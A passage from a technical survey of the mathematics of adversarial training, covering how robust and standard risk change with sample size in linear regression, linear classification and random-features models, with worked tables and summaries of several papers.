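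| training attack | n/d = 2 | n/d = 10 | unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00, 4.10 | 1.11, 2.28 | 1.00, 2.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.42, 2.31 | 1.25, 1.84 | 1.23, 1.76 |
| 0.7 | 1.46, 2.09 | 1.48, 1.84 | 1.54, 1.82 |
| 1 | 1.70, 1.97 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

With unlimited data, training at an attack strength above 0.5 raises both risks. With two samples per dimension, training at 0.7 instead of 0.5 lowers the robust risk from 2.31 to 2.09 and hardly changes the standard risk. The weights are still too long after training at 0.5, and the stronger attack shortens them. With ten samples per dimension, the two training attacks give almost the same robust risk, but the stronger one gives a much higher standard risk.

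So part of the harm at high n/d comes from keeping ε fixed while the data grow. Tuning ε for the lowest robust risk would mean using a strong training attack at n/d = 2 and weakening it as the number of samples grows. The standard risk would then fall over most of this range, from about 1.7 to 1.23, whereas with ε fixed at 1 it rises from 1.70 to 2.

### Other norms and correlated inputs

The shrunken copies of β are specific to ℓ2 attacks on uncorrelated inputs with equal variances. For a general attack, the dual norm of w replaces the length ‖w‖ in the robust risk, and for correlated inputs, the distance between w and β depends on the covariance matrix. Scetbon and Dohmatob use this formula to study how robust ordinary gradient descent is when it starts at zero and stops early, with unlimited clean data and no noise.

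With independent inputs of equal variance, gradient descent moves in a straight line from zero to β. It passes through every shrunken copy of β, so stopping at the right time gives the robust optimum for any ℓ2 attack without adversarial training. With correlated inputs the path bends, but for ℓ2 attacks some model on it still has a robust risk at most 1.69 times the lowest possible.

No such guarantee exists for other norms. The counterexample has two independent inputs with true coefficients 1/√m and 1, for large m. The adversary's limit is on a weighted combination of the two perturbations, so it can move the first input by up to ε√m but the second by only ε/√m. Dropping the first coefficient raises the standard risk by only 1/m and removes almost all of the attack's effect, so the lowest robust risk tends to zero as m grows. Throughout training, gradient descent's coefficients are the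 true ones shrunk by a common factor. It therefore cannot drop only the first, and its robust risk stays bounded away from zero. Scaling the inputs to match the attack before running gradient descent solves the problem in this case.

A second paper with the main title *Robust Linear Regression* (Dohmatob and Scetbon, 2023) includes label noise and covers every norm and covariance matrix. It considers the w that minimises the sum of the squared prediction error relative to β and ε² times the squared dual norm of w. Its main result is that this w has a robust risk within a constant factor of the lowest possible, and that the factor does not depend on the dimension, the covariance or the norm.

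For an ℓ2 attack this is ridge regression with penalty ε². In the running example with ε = 0.5 it gives k = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The robust risk is 1.85, about 5% above the optimum of 1.76, and the standard risk is 1.04, compared with 1.23 for adversarial training with plenty of data. The two models are equivalent under a theorem that ignores constant factors, although the adversarially trained model has nearly six times the excess standard risk of the ridge model. Dohmatob and Scetbon call the excess standard risk of their model the "free lunch" threshold, because accepting more than that improves robustness by at most a constant factor.

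Accuracy on clean inputs can increase robust risk much more under ℓ∞ attacks than under ℓ2 attacks. Suppose there are 10,000 independent inputs with standard deviation 0.01, of which 100 have a true coefficient of 1 and the rest have 0, and there is no label noise. The true score then has a standard deviation of 0.1. An adversary that moves each input by up to 0.01, one standard deviation, can shift the true model's score by 100 × 0.01 = 1. The true model therefore has a robust risk of 1, compared with 0.01 for the zero model. Halving every coefficient does not help much, because the attack can still shift the score by 0.5. Dohmatob and Scetbon show that this conflict between accuracy and robustness persists in high dimension for any model whose error on clean inputs is a fixed fraction below that of the zero model.

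Both papers mainly describe the infinite-data limit, so they show what error the learning curves approach under other attacks, but not whether the error rises with more data before reaching that limit.

### One pass through the data

Sabelli analyses one-pass stochastic gradient descent, where each step uses one new sample. The risk during training is therefore a learning curve, with n/d as the time.

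At each step the weights move by γ/d times the gradient of half the attacked squared loss, where γ is the step size. On average, these steps follow the adaptive ridge regression already described. Let ρ be ‖w‖ divided by the square root of the standard risk. The ridge penalty at any moment is

λ = ( ε² + √(2/π) ε/ρ ) / ( 1 + √(2/π) ερ )

and the attack multiplies the step size of the ridge problem by 1 + √(2/π)ερ. Early on, w is short and the errors are large, so ρ is small and the penalty is strong. As the fit improves, ρ grows and the penalty weakens.

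Sabelli assumes that ρ settles at a constant and supports this with simulations. At the final λ, the learned coefficient along an input direction with variance v is v/(v + λ) times the true one, so the attack shrinks the coefficients most in directions where the inputs vary little. If all variances equal 1, every coefficient is multiplied by 1/(1 + λ). In the running example with ε = 0.5 and very small steps, ρ tends to 0.47 and λ to 0.93, which gives k = 0.52 again.

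Very small steps also remove the double-descent peak. Each sample is new, so the average step follows the gradient of the true robust risk, and the weights cannot fit the noise in old labels. When the weights start near zero and ε = 0.5, the standard risk falls towards 1.23. At ε = 1, weights that start near zero stay there, so the permanent rise also disappears.

More data can still hurt if training starts from a good ordinary model. Suppose w begins at β and adversarial training continues on fresh samples at ε = 0.5 with very small steps. The weights then shrink from β to 0.52β. The standard risk rises with each batch of samples, going from 1.00 to 1.23, while the robust risk falls from 2.05 to 1.76.

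Larger steps can also undo progress during training. In ordinary least squares without label noise, a constant step size below 2 moves w closer to β throughout training when the inputs have variance 1. Sabelli proves that under attack, no constant step size guarantees steady progress towards the robust optimum, even without label noise. The average gradient is zero at that optimum, but the attacked loss on each sample still has a nonzero gradient, so the weights keep fluctuating around it.

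In the running example, which has label noise, the equations for γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.5 settle at a standard risk of about 1.44 instead of 1.23. Ordinary one-pass training with the same step size settles at 1.33 instead of 1. A model that starts at the robust optimum therefore gets worse as it trains on more samples, until the step size decreases.

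## Linear classification in high dimension: logistic, hinge and margin-based training

Shrinking the weights towards zero, which caused much of the harm in regression, does not change a linear classifier's predictions unless the weights reach zero. As long as they remain nonzero, extra data can raise the error rate only by turning the weight vector away from the best direction. The learning curves described alongside the exact results all fall as data accumulate, for both clean and attacked inputs. In the same set-up, however, the clean error rises with more data in at least one case, under a strong ℓ∞ attack and a strong ridge penalty.

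### Data models, losses and the size of the attack

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi study the Gaussian mixture, in which an input is yμ plus Gaussian noise. The length of μ now stays fixed as d grows, so the classes overlap however large d is. Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, cover this mixture and a second model, in which the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and the label depends on the score β·x, where β is the true weight vector. The label is either the sign of the score or random, with a probability given by the logistic function of the score.

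Two later papers build on the second model. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) lets features differ in how informative they are and how easy they are to attack. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) studies which penalty on the weights works best against a given attack.

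All four papers solve the same kind of training problem,

minimise over w:  average of L( yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖∗ ) + penalty on w

where ‖w‖∗ is the dual norm of the attack and L is convex and decreasing. Examples are the hinge loss, the logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) and the exponential loss e⁻ᵐ, each a function of the margin m.

| | data | attack | penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi | Gaussian mixture | ℓp | none |
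| Taheri and colleagues | mixture; logistic or sign labels | ℓp | ridge |
| Tanner and colleagues | labels from a noisy true score | ℓ2, weighted by feature | ridge |
| Vilucchio and colleagues | labels from a noisy true score | ℓp or weighted ℓ2 | ℓp or weighted ridge |

For the limit to be informative, ε has to scale with d at a rate that depends on the norm. As in regression, when the noise has variance 1 per coordinate, an ℓ2 attack shifts a score by ε standard deviations, so ε can stay fixed. An ℓ∞ attack shifts it by ε√d standard deviations if all weights have the same size. At d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, that is ten standard deviations, enough to flip almost every answer. If ε shrinks faster than 1/√d, the attack on such a classifier has no effect in the limit. The papers therefore set ε = ε₀/√d for ℓ∞ attacks and keep ε₀ fixed. An ℓ1 attack shifts the score by ε times the largest weight,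 so ε has to grow like √d.

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi give another reason for this scaling. An adversary who can add or subtract 2μ turns any input into a typical member of the other class, so an interesting attack should be comparable to μ in the attack's own norm. (Vilucchio and colleagues print the power of d upside down in their assumption for ℓp attacks. Taken literally, it would let an ℓ∞ attack grow like √d.)

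### Errors from an angle and a norm

For a mixture with noise of variance 1 in every direction and equally common classes, the error rates of any w are

clean error = Φ( −μ·w / ‖w‖₂ )

robust error = Φ( −(μ·w − ε‖w‖∗) / ‖w‖₂ )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Let c be the cosine of the angle between w and μ. The clean error is then Φ(−c‖μ‖₂), and under an ℓ2 attack the robust error is Φ(ε − c‖μ‖₂). Both depend on w only through c, so any change in training that lowers one also lowers the other. Under an ℓ∞ attack the robust error also depends on ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is smallest when a few coordinates carry all the weight.

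When β assigns the labels without noise, the clean error is the angle between w and β divided by π. The robust error is the clean error plus the boundary error, which is the share of inputs that w classifies correctly but that the attack can push across its boundary. Even when w = β, an ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.5 can push 38% of inputs across the boundary, and more data does not reduce this share. This is probably why Taheri and colleagues find that adversarial training hardly improves the robust error for sign labels at a given n/d.

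The exact theory gives the angle and the norms. Tanner and colleagues obtain them using approximate message passing, and the other three papers use the Gaussian comparison theorem.

### Robust separability

A training set is robustly separable if some w classifies every point correctly under any attack of size up to ε, that is, if yᵢ(w·xᵢ) > ε‖w‖∗ for all i. For an ℓ2 attack, this means every point lies on the correct side of the boundary, more than ε away.

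Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi prove that, for the mixture, this property disappears abruptly at a particular sample ratio. Below it the data are robustly separable with probability tending to 1, and above it with probability tending to 0. For an ℓ2 attack their formula can be rearranged to

threshold n/d = max over c of (1 − c²) / E[ (ε − c‖μ‖₂ + g)₊² ]

where g is a standard Gaussian number and the subscript + replaces negative values by zero. The numerator is the share of w that is free to fit accidental patterns in the noise. The denominator measures how far short of the margin the points fall before that fitting. (The general theorem prints a minimum where the paper's own examples take a maximum. A minimum would put the threshold at zero.)

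The best c in this formula is also the alignment of the trained model at the threshold, so it gives the clean error there. For ‖μ‖₂ = 1:

| attack ε | threshold n/d | clean error at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.70 | 27.0% |
| 0.25 | 2.32 | 27.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 28.8% |
| 1 | 0.72 | 30.8% |

A stronger attack lowers the separability threshold because the points must be separated by a larger margin. Even at ε = 1, when the attack can move a class centre to the origin, a training set with fewer than 0.72 samples per dimension is robustly separable. Taheri and colleagues conjecture a similar threshold for labels generated from a true score.

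Below the threshold, multiplying a separating w by a large number pushes the logistic loss on every attacked point towards zero. The unpenalised weights therefore grow without limit, and only their direction matters. Gradient descent on the logistic or exponential loss tends to the direction of the shortest w that satisfies

yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖∗ ≥ 1 for all i

For an ℓ2 attack, dividing by ‖w‖₂ shows that this w maximizes the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. It is therefore the ordinary maximum-margin classifier whatever the value of ε, and adversarial training does not change its predictions. Under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, adversarial training changes the direction of w, and Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find that it raises the clean error in this regime.

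They list the hinge loss among the losses with this maximum-margin limit, but the hinge loss reaches exactly zero at finite weights, so gradient descent can stop at any of many solutions. A tiny ridge penalty, such as the one Taheri and colleagues use, selects the one with the smallest norm.

Above the threshold, no w satisfies every constraint. The unpenalised weights are then finite, all minimisers have the same two error rates, and even an ℓ2 attack changes the direction of w.

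### How the errors move with n

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi train without a penalty and plot clean and robust accuracy against d/n for several attack strengths. Their simulations use 400 dimensions, 100 trials and a mean whose coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance 1/d. Under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, clean accuracy always rises as n/d grows, slowly in one regime and faster in the other. Taheri and colleagues use the hinge loss with a ridge penalty of 0.0001 in 200 dimensions. Both error rates fall throughout as n/d grows, with a second sharp drop just after the separability threshold. For sign labels, both errors also fall as n/d grows, under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

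The peak seen in least squares is absent here because the length of the weights does not matter. Near the separability threshold, the weights of an unpenalised classifier become enormous, as regression weights do near n = d, but their direction remains reasonable. At n/d = 3.70, for example, the ordinary maximum-margin classifier has a cosine of 0.61 with μ. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi note that others have found double descent in ordinary classification when the model is given only some of the relevant features.

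Above the threshold, an ℓ2 adversary lowers the clean error at every n/d they plot, and a stronger training attack lowers it further. The average of yᵢxᵢ over the training set, written ū below, explains why. Zero weights minimise the unpenalised adversarial loss exactly when ‖ū‖₂ ≤ ε. As ε approaches ‖ū‖₂ from below, the weights become so short that the loss is almost linear over the range of scores, and w points along ū. If nothing is known about the direction of μ, this is the best available estimate of it. For ‖μ‖₂ = 1, its clean error is

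Φ( −√( (n/d) / (1 + n/d) ) )

At n/d = 1.51 this gives 21.9%, compared with 28.8% for the maximum-margin classifier.

A strong ridge penalty also shortens the weights and turns w towards ū, even without an adversary. When the penalty is optimally tuned, training against an ℓ2 adversary therefore gives no further improvement in this mixture, on clean or attacked inputs. Consistent with this, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find that classifying with ū gives better robust accuracy under ℓ2 attacks than unpenalised adversarial training, though mostly by a small amount.

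More data can nevertheless drive the robust model's weights to zero, as in regression. For large d, ‖ū‖₂² is close to ‖μ‖₂² + d/n, which falls as n grows. With ‖μ‖₂ = 1 and ε = 1.2, the weights become exactly zero at n/d = 2.27. The classifier misclassifies about 20% of clean inputs just before that point, and can't classify any inputs once its weights are zero. This happens only when ε > ‖μ‖₂, and Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi end their curves where the weights reach zero.

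The effect of ℓ∞ adversarial training on clean error depends on the amount of data. At very small n/d, Taheri and colleagues find almost the same clean error for every training attack. With more data, adversarial training gives a lower clean error than ordinary training, and with a great deal of data it gives a higher one. Both models still improve as the amount of data grows.

The best attack strength for training also depends on n/d. In the ℓ∞ experiments of Taheri and colleagues, the training attack strength that minimises robust error is typically larger than the strength used at test time and decreases as the amount of data grows, much as in regression.

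### Unlimited data, and a clean error that rises

With unlimited data from the mixture, every decreasing loss is minimized in the same direction, with or without a ridge penalty, because among weights of a given length the loss is lowest where μ·w − ε‖w‖∗ is largest. Under an ℓ2 attack weaker than the signal, that direction is μ, so adversarial training does not reduce clean accuracy. Under an ℓ∞ attack, it is the soft-thresholded mean from Dobriban and colleagues.

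Their result gives the line that learning curves approach. The next table shows this line for a mean with independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 1/d and an ℓ∞ attack of size ε₀/√d.

| ε₀ | robust optimum: clean error | robust optimum: robust error | w = μ: robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 17.0% | 25.9% | 27.4% |
| 1 | 20.7% | 34.9% | 42.0% |
| 2 | 33.6% | 45.7% | 72.4% |
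| 3 | 44.7% | 49.2% | 91.8% |

Defending against weak attacks lowers clean accuracy only slightly. At ε₀ = 0.5, the robust optimum is 1.1 percentage points less accurate than w = μ on clean inputs and 1.5 points more accurate on attacked ones. At ε₀ = 2, it is 17.7 points less accurate on clean inputs and almost 27 points more accurate on attacked ones.

For strong attacks, this limit lies above the clean error of a model trained on less data. The case with a strong ridge penalty can be worked out by hand. If the penalty keeps the weights short enough, every attacked training margin stays below 1, where the hinge loss is a straight line. The trained w is then proportional to ū after soft-thresholding by ε. With s = √(1 + d/n), k = ε₀/s and φ for the normal density, its clean error in the proportional limit is

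Φ( −√2 Φ(−k) / (s√h) ),  where h = (1 + k²)Φ(−k) − kφ(k)

| n/d | clean error, ε₀ = 1 | clean error, ε₀ = 2 | robust error, ε₀ = 2 | clean error, ε₀ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 33.3% | 35.2% | 70.9% | 37.9% |
| 0.5 | 29.4% | 33.0% | 62.4% | 38.0% |
| 1 | 26.1% | 32.0% | 55.2% | 39.5% |
| 4 | 22.3% | 32.5% | 48.0% | 42.8% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 33.1% | 46.6% | 43.9% |
| unlimited | 20.7% | 33.6% | 45.7% | 44.7% |

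At ε₀ = 1, more data always helps. At ε₀ = 2, the clean error is lowest at a little over one sample per dimension and then rises, while the robust error keeps falling. As with the linear loss, the clean error rises because more data removes weak but useful features. This permanent rise first appears at about ε₀ = 1.5, where the attack exceeds the means of about 87% of the features.

Tuning the ridge penalty for clean accuracy cannot prevent this rise in clean error. With unlimited data, every ridge penalty leads to the same direction, so at ε₀ = 3 the clean error ends at 44.7% whatever the penalty. At n/d = 0.25, a strong penalty achieves 37.9%, and the best one does at least as well. Weakening the training attack as data accumulate would prevent the rise but would cause more errors under the full attack. The calculation does not establish whether unpenalised training, which Javanmard and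 Soltanolkotabi plot, behaves the same way at these attack strengths. These strengths are extreme, since the robust error stays above 45% at ε₀ = 2 even with unlimited data.

### Features of different strength, and the choice of penalty

Tanner and colleagues prove that a lasting gap between adversarial and ordinary training under ℓ2 attacks requires more than one kind of feature. If all features have the same variance and the same exposure to attack, the two methods differ in clean and robust error by at most a constant times d/n. They say that this result covers the setting of Javanmard and colleagues, but it can cover only the input distribution. That setting is a regression problem, in which prediction error depends on the length of w and a gap remains with unlimited data.

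The theorem also allows any training attack, but it should exclude some. For noise-free labels and ‖β‖₂ = 1, ‖ū‖₂² is close to 2/π + d/n, so an attack of ε = 1 reduces the weights to zero when n/d is at least 2.75.

The gap can persist when there are two kinds of features. Tanner and colleagues split the features into a robust and a fragile block, equally useful for predicting the label, and vary how much of the training attack falls on each. The curves then level off at different values. Protecting the fragile block more during training raises the clean error and lowers the boundary error. The sum of the two errors can rise or fall, but Tanner and colleagues prove that shifting protection towards the fragile block lowers it when the test-time attack is weak enough. Protecting both blocks equally works well because the same perturbation affects fragile features more. Uniform protection was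 also effective in experiments on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images.

The trade-off comes from features that matter for the label. When the attack concentrates on directions that are on average perpendicular to β, a strong enough training attack removes the boundary error without reducing clean accuracy. If the attack instead concentrates on β, robust error is lowest at a single intermediate strength of the training attack.

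Tanner and colleagues also tune the ridge penalty for the lowest clean error at each n/d, using identical features. The clean error still depends on the training attack, so the attack does more than add a ridge penalty. For small ε, they approximate the adversarial training loss by the ordinary loss plus two penalties, one proportional to the weights' norm and the other to its square, with coefficients that depend on the data.

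Vilucchio and colleagues instead change the shape of the penalty, tuning its strength each time. Against an ℓ∞ attack with ε₀ = 0.2, they compare penalties on the sums of |wⱼ|, |wⱼ|² (ridge) and |wⱼ|³. The |wⱼ| penalty has the lowest robust error when data are scarce. It penalises the dual norm of the attack, which is the quantity the adversary exploits, and it is the only one of the three whose boundary error tends to zero as n/d tends to zero. It outperforms ridge only when n/d is small and ε is large.

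At n/d = 1, the best power moves smoothly from 2 without an attack to 1 under a strong one, so neither ridge nor the dual norm is optimal for attacks in between. A general bound on the difference between training and test error is consistent with this shift, because it has one term for clean data and another that grows with ε times the largest dual norm the penalty allows. Both terms shrink like 1/√n, and the choice of penalty matters less as n grows.

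### Attacks that leave the true label alone

A robust error of 38% for a perfect classifier suggests that the measure counts some correct answers as errors. When the adversary pushes an input across the true boundary, the correct label changes, and the model should change its answer too. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* separates these cases from real mistakes by defining an attack as consistent if it flips the model's answer and leaves the true score β·x unchanged. This is stricter than leaving the label unchanged, so the resulting error is a lower bound on the error from label-preserving attacks.

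For a linear truth, a consistent change δ must satisfy β·δ = 0. The adversary can use only the part of w that is perpendicular to β, written w⊥. An ℓ2 attack of size ε can therefore flip the model's answer consistently if and only if

ε‖w⊥‖₂ ≥ |w·x|

For other norms, the minimum over t of the dual norm ‖w − tβ‖∗ replaces ‖w⊥‖₂. A model perfectly aligned with β has no consistent attacks, but the condition for an unrestricted attack, ε‖w‖∗ ≥ |w·x|, does not depend on β.

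For Gaussian inputs with variance 1 per coordinate, an ℓ2 adversary can find a consistent attack on a share 2Φ(ε sin θ) − 1 of inputs, where θ is the angle between w and β. Without the restriction the share is 2Φ(ε) − 1. (The paper scales its inputs to have length about 1, so its attack sizes are smaller by a factor of √d.)

The strongly penalised classifier from above shows how this share changes with data. It points along ū, and for noise-free labels sin²θ = (π/2)/(n/d + π/2). With ε = 0.5:

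| n/d | clean error | inputs open to any attack | inputs open to a consistent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6% | 38.3% | 30.4% |
| 10 | 12.0% | 38.3% | 14.6% |
| 100 | 4.0% | 38.3% | 5.0% |

The total number of vulnerable inputs is the same at n/d = 1 and n/d = 100, but the share of them open to a consistent attack falls from four fifths to about one in eight. Someone who counted all flipped answers would therefore conclude that a hundredfold increase in data has no effect on robustness, even though the flips that are certainly mistakes fall by five sixths.

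The paper's own curves support this. All its error measures fall as n/d grows, under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and the consistent robust error starts at the same level as the usual robust error and falls faster. (The text describes these models as robustly trained, but the caption describes them as ordinary models with a tuned penalty.) At any finite n/d, some consistent attacks remain if the true weights β have a continuous distribution, because even the best possible estimator is then slightly misaligned with β.

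## Random-features regression: model size separated from input dimension

A linear model has one weight per input coordinate, so doubling the number of weights requires data of twice the dimension. Learning curves for linear regression therefore mix the effects of model size and input dimension. Hiding some coordinates from the model would make it smaller, but the result would depend on an arbitrary choice of which ones to hide.

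In a random-features model, the number of parameters can be chosen independently of the input dimension. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, derived the model's exact robust risk and found that extra parameters often increase it. Their formulas also show that, when the model size is fixed, more data can raise the robust risk temporarily and, under a strong attack, the standard risk permanently.

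### A network with a random first layer

The labels follow the linear rule y = β·x + noise, with d independent Gaussian inputs. The true vector β now has length 1 and the noise has variance τ², so a model that always predicts zero has standard and robust risks of 1 + τ².

The model is a two-layer network with N hidden units,

f(x) = Σ θⱼ σ(wⱼ·x)

The wⱼ are random unit vectors, drawn before training and never changed. Training chooses only the N output weights θⱼ. The activation is a shifted ReLU, σ(z) = max(z, 0) − 1/√(2π), where the shift gives each feature a mean of zero. The loss is the squared error, and the adversary can move each input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε.

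In the limit, N, n and d go to infinity together, with N/d and n/d fixed. The interpolation threshold is at N = n, whatever d is.

The number of features also determines how well the network can represent the linear rule. With unlimited data and no attack, the best output weights leave 45% of the signal's variance unexplained when N = d, 14% when N = 3d and 4% when N = 10d. Under the same conditions, a linear model with access to all its inputs would leave none of it unexplained.

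### From ReLU units to a Gaussian problem

The proof ends with the same Gaussian comparison theorem as for linear regression. Before applying it, Hassani and Javanmard have to deal with the nonlinear units, which takes three steps.

They begin with the worst attack. In a linear model the adversary's best move has a closed form, but a ReLU has a kink at zero, and an attack that pushes units across their kinks could in principle do something complicated. In high dimension it hardly can. The attack has a fixed length and has to act on all N units at once, so it changes the input of a typical unit by only about ε/√d, whereas that input is itself of order 1. Very few units are close enough to zero to change sign. Hassani and Javanmard show that at most about d^(2/3) log d of the N units matter here, and that ignoring their sign changes alters the output by at most about log(d)/d^(1/6). The network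 is then effectively linear in the attack, and the largest absolute error is

|y − f(x)| + ε × (length of the slope at x)

The slope at x is the sum of θⱼwⱼ over the units active at x. The error bound shrinks slowly as d grows. At d = 1,000, d^(1/6) is only about 3, so the bound alone does not guarantee a small error at realistic sizes.

Each training point activates a different set of units and so has its own slope. Hassani and Javanmard prove that the length of the slope is nevertheless almost the same for all but a vanishing fraction of the training points. Its square is close to

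G² = ¼‖Σ θⱼwⱼ‖² + ¼‖θ‖²

The cross terms have a weight of ¼ because two different units are both active at about a quarter of inputs, and the squared terms have a weight of ½ because a single unit is active at half of them. G plays the role that the length of w played in linear regression. Its first part is the slope of the linear function closest to the network, and its second part comes from the nonlinearity, which makes the network's slope vary with the input.

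What remains is to remove the nonlinearity from the predictions. Any activation splits into a constant, a linear part and a remainder uncorrelated with both. For the shifted ReLU the constant is zero, and the proof replaces each feature by

½ wⱼ·x + 0.301 uⱼ

where the uⱼ are independent standard Gaussian numbers, drawn afresh for every example. The second coefficient is √(1/4 − 1/(2π)), which gives the substitute the same variance as the real feature. The remainder is of course not random, since x determines it completely. But the model only ever uses a weighted sum of many features, and if no single weight is too large, that sum behaves as if the remainders were independent noise. This replacement is known as Gaussian equivalence.

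Others had proved Gaussian equivalence for ordinary training. The proof that Hassani and Javanmard build on requires a smooth, odd activation function, and the ReLU is neither, so they use a different central limit theorem. They also handle the attack term, which the earlier proof did not contain. They add a small penalty on the weights during the proof and let it go to zero at the end.

After these steps, the standard risk is

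R₀ = τ² + ‖½ Σ θⱼwⱼ − β‖² + 0.091‖θ‖²

and the robust risk has the same form as in linear regression:

R₀ + ε²G² + 2√(2/π) ε G √R₀

The last term of R₀ is the price of the nonlinearity on clean inputs. It acts like extra noise in every prediction.

### The scalar problem and a simulation

The comparison theorem then reduces training to a problem in five numbers, similar to the one for linear regression. The part of the signal that the features cannot express now acts as additional label noise. The random first layer affects the problem only through the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products wⱼ·wₖ. Their limiting distribution, the Marchenko–Pastur law, depends only on N/d.

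Hassani and Javanmard checked the result by running gradient descent on the adversarial loss with d = 100, n = 300 and τ² = 0.5, averaging over repeated runs. The simulated robust risks lie very close to the predicted curves, including those for ε = 1 and ε = 2. This agreement matters more than usual because the error bound for the first step of the proof is too weak to guarantee anything at d = 100.

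### Robust risk against the number of features

In the main curves, n/d stays at 3 while N increases. Without an attack, the risk shows the familiar double descent, with a peak at N = n and its lowest value for an infinitely wide network.

With an attack, the peak moves to networks with more features than samples, and it moves further as ε grows. The peak in linear regression shifts in the same direction.

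For weak attacks, the robust risk is lowest at a finite number of features N, and adding more features raises it. Without label noise, this holds for ε up to 0.5, and the best N is larger than n. With label noise τ² = 0.5, it holds only for ε up to 0.05.

For ε of 1 or more, the risk rises to a peak and then declines, but never drops below 1 + τ². Hassani and Javanmard call it somewhat surprising that an adversarially trained network of any size does worse under attack than a model that ignores its input. The smallest networks actually tie with that model. For τ² = 0.5 and ε = 1, all the trained weights are exactly zero until N is about half of n.

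They also vary n/d. At ε = 0.1, one set of risk curves rises over the whole plotted range when n/d is 100 or 1,000. In another set, the best network has fewer features than samples once n/d is at least 10. The first features must still lower the risk under such a weak attack, because a network with no features predicts zero. But at n/d = 100 the network already has d features when N/n is 0.01, so this initial improvement happens in a narrow strip at the left edge of the plot. The rising curves therefore compare networks that are already wide relative to the input dimension.

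### Why a very wide network memorises

The formulas for R₀ and G explain why extra width stops helping. Suppose N is much larger than n. The network can then reproduce every training label using only the remainders uⱼ, without learning anything about β. The output weights that do this have a squared length of about (1 + τ²)n/(0.091N), which makes

G² ≈ 5.5 (1 + τ²) n/N

This tends to zero as N grows. With 100 features per sample, τ² = 0.5 and ε = 1, a network that memorises in this way has an adversarial training loss of about 0.08.

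Adversarial training finds a loss at least as low. The loss is never smaller than ε²G², so the trained network must also have a small G. Its linear part must then be small too, because ½‖Σ θⱼwⱼ‖ cannot exceed G. As N/n goes to infinity at any fixed ε above zero, the linear part therefore vanishes, and the network's outputs on fresh inputs are close to zero. Its adversarial training loss goes to 0, while its robust risk goes to 1 + τ².

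Ordinary training avoids this because it picks the shortest θ that fits the data. When N is much larger than d, a linear part of length 1 needs a θ with a squared length of only about 4d/N, so learning β requires about as short a θ as memorising does. Under adversarial training, a linear part is penalised by its full slope, while memorising still incurs almost no penalty.

This also explains the shape of the published curves. Under a weak attack, the risk falls below 1 + τ² at moderate model sizes and must then rise back towards it, while under a strong attack the risk falls towards 1 + τ².

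### The same formulas as data accumulate

Hassani and Javanmard put N/n on the horizontal axis and draw a separate curve for each n/d, so a fixed network moves from one curve to another as its training set grows. For example, a network with N = 30d is at N/n = 10 on the curve for n/d = 3, and at N/n = 0.3 on the curve for n/d = 100. They do not plot the risk of a fixed network against n, the standard risk of the robust model, or the gap between that risk and the ordinary model's, although the scalar problem determines all three.

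As in linear regression, the robust risk with no training data equals that of the zero model, here 1 + τ², and it cannot be higher than this in the limit of unlimited data. For ε of 1 or more, the published curves at n/d = 3 lie above 1 + τ² for every network that has not been reduced to zero. For each of these networks, more data must therefore raise the robust risk somewhere before n/d = 3 and lower it somewhere after.

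The next table shows this for a network with N = 3d and τ² = 0.5. The attack strength is the same in training and testing.

| n/d | ordinary model, standard risk | ε = 0.5, standard risk | ε = 0.5, robust risk | ε = 1, standard risk | ε = 1, robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.48 | 1.38 | 2.6 | 1.25 | 3.1 |
| 3 | infinite | 1.03 | 2.0 | 1.23 | 1.8 |
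| 10 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 1.45 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| unlimited | 0.64 | 0.85 | 1.30 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

At ε = 0.5, the robust risk rises from 1.5 to more than 2.6 as the training set grows, and does not fall back below 1.5 until there are almost ten samples per dimension. The standard risk falls over the same range. The gap to the ordinary model starts negative, diverges to negative infinity at n = N, where the ordinary model's risk is infinite, and ends at 0.21.

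At ε = 1, extra data also does permanent damage on clean inputs. The standard risk falls to about 1.23 and then returns to 1.5, because the trained weights shrink to exactly zero. Writing m for N/d, this happens once

ε ≥ √(π/2) · √( q/(1 + τ²) + t·N/n )

with q = 1 + m/2 − √(1 + m²/4) and t = 1 − (2/π)(1 − q/m).

The term with N/n corresponds to d/n in linear regression, so a wider network needs more data before its weights vanish. For τ² = 0.5 and ε = 1, the weights vanish at 1.6 samples per dimension when N = d, at 8.9 when N = 3d and at 117 when N = 10d. With more than about 22 features per input dimension they never vanish, because a wide enough network can express the linear rule so well that keeping a small part of it lowers the adversarial loss even under this attack.

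Hassani and Javanmard note that other researchers have found that more data improves the trade-off between standard and robust error. They consider this consistent with their own result because more data can reduce overparametrization. This explanation holds once n is past the value where robust risk peaks. Before that point, adding samples also makes the network less overparametrized, but robust risk rises.

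With unlimited data, adding features can never raise the robust risk, because training could set their weights to zero. At ε = 0.5 and τ² = 0.5, the lowest possible robust risk is 1.30 for N = 3d and 1.14 for an infinitely wide network. A large network is therefore a disadvantage only when there are too few samples relative to features, and this shortage is the "curse" in the paper's title.

### Smooth interpolation needs many parameters

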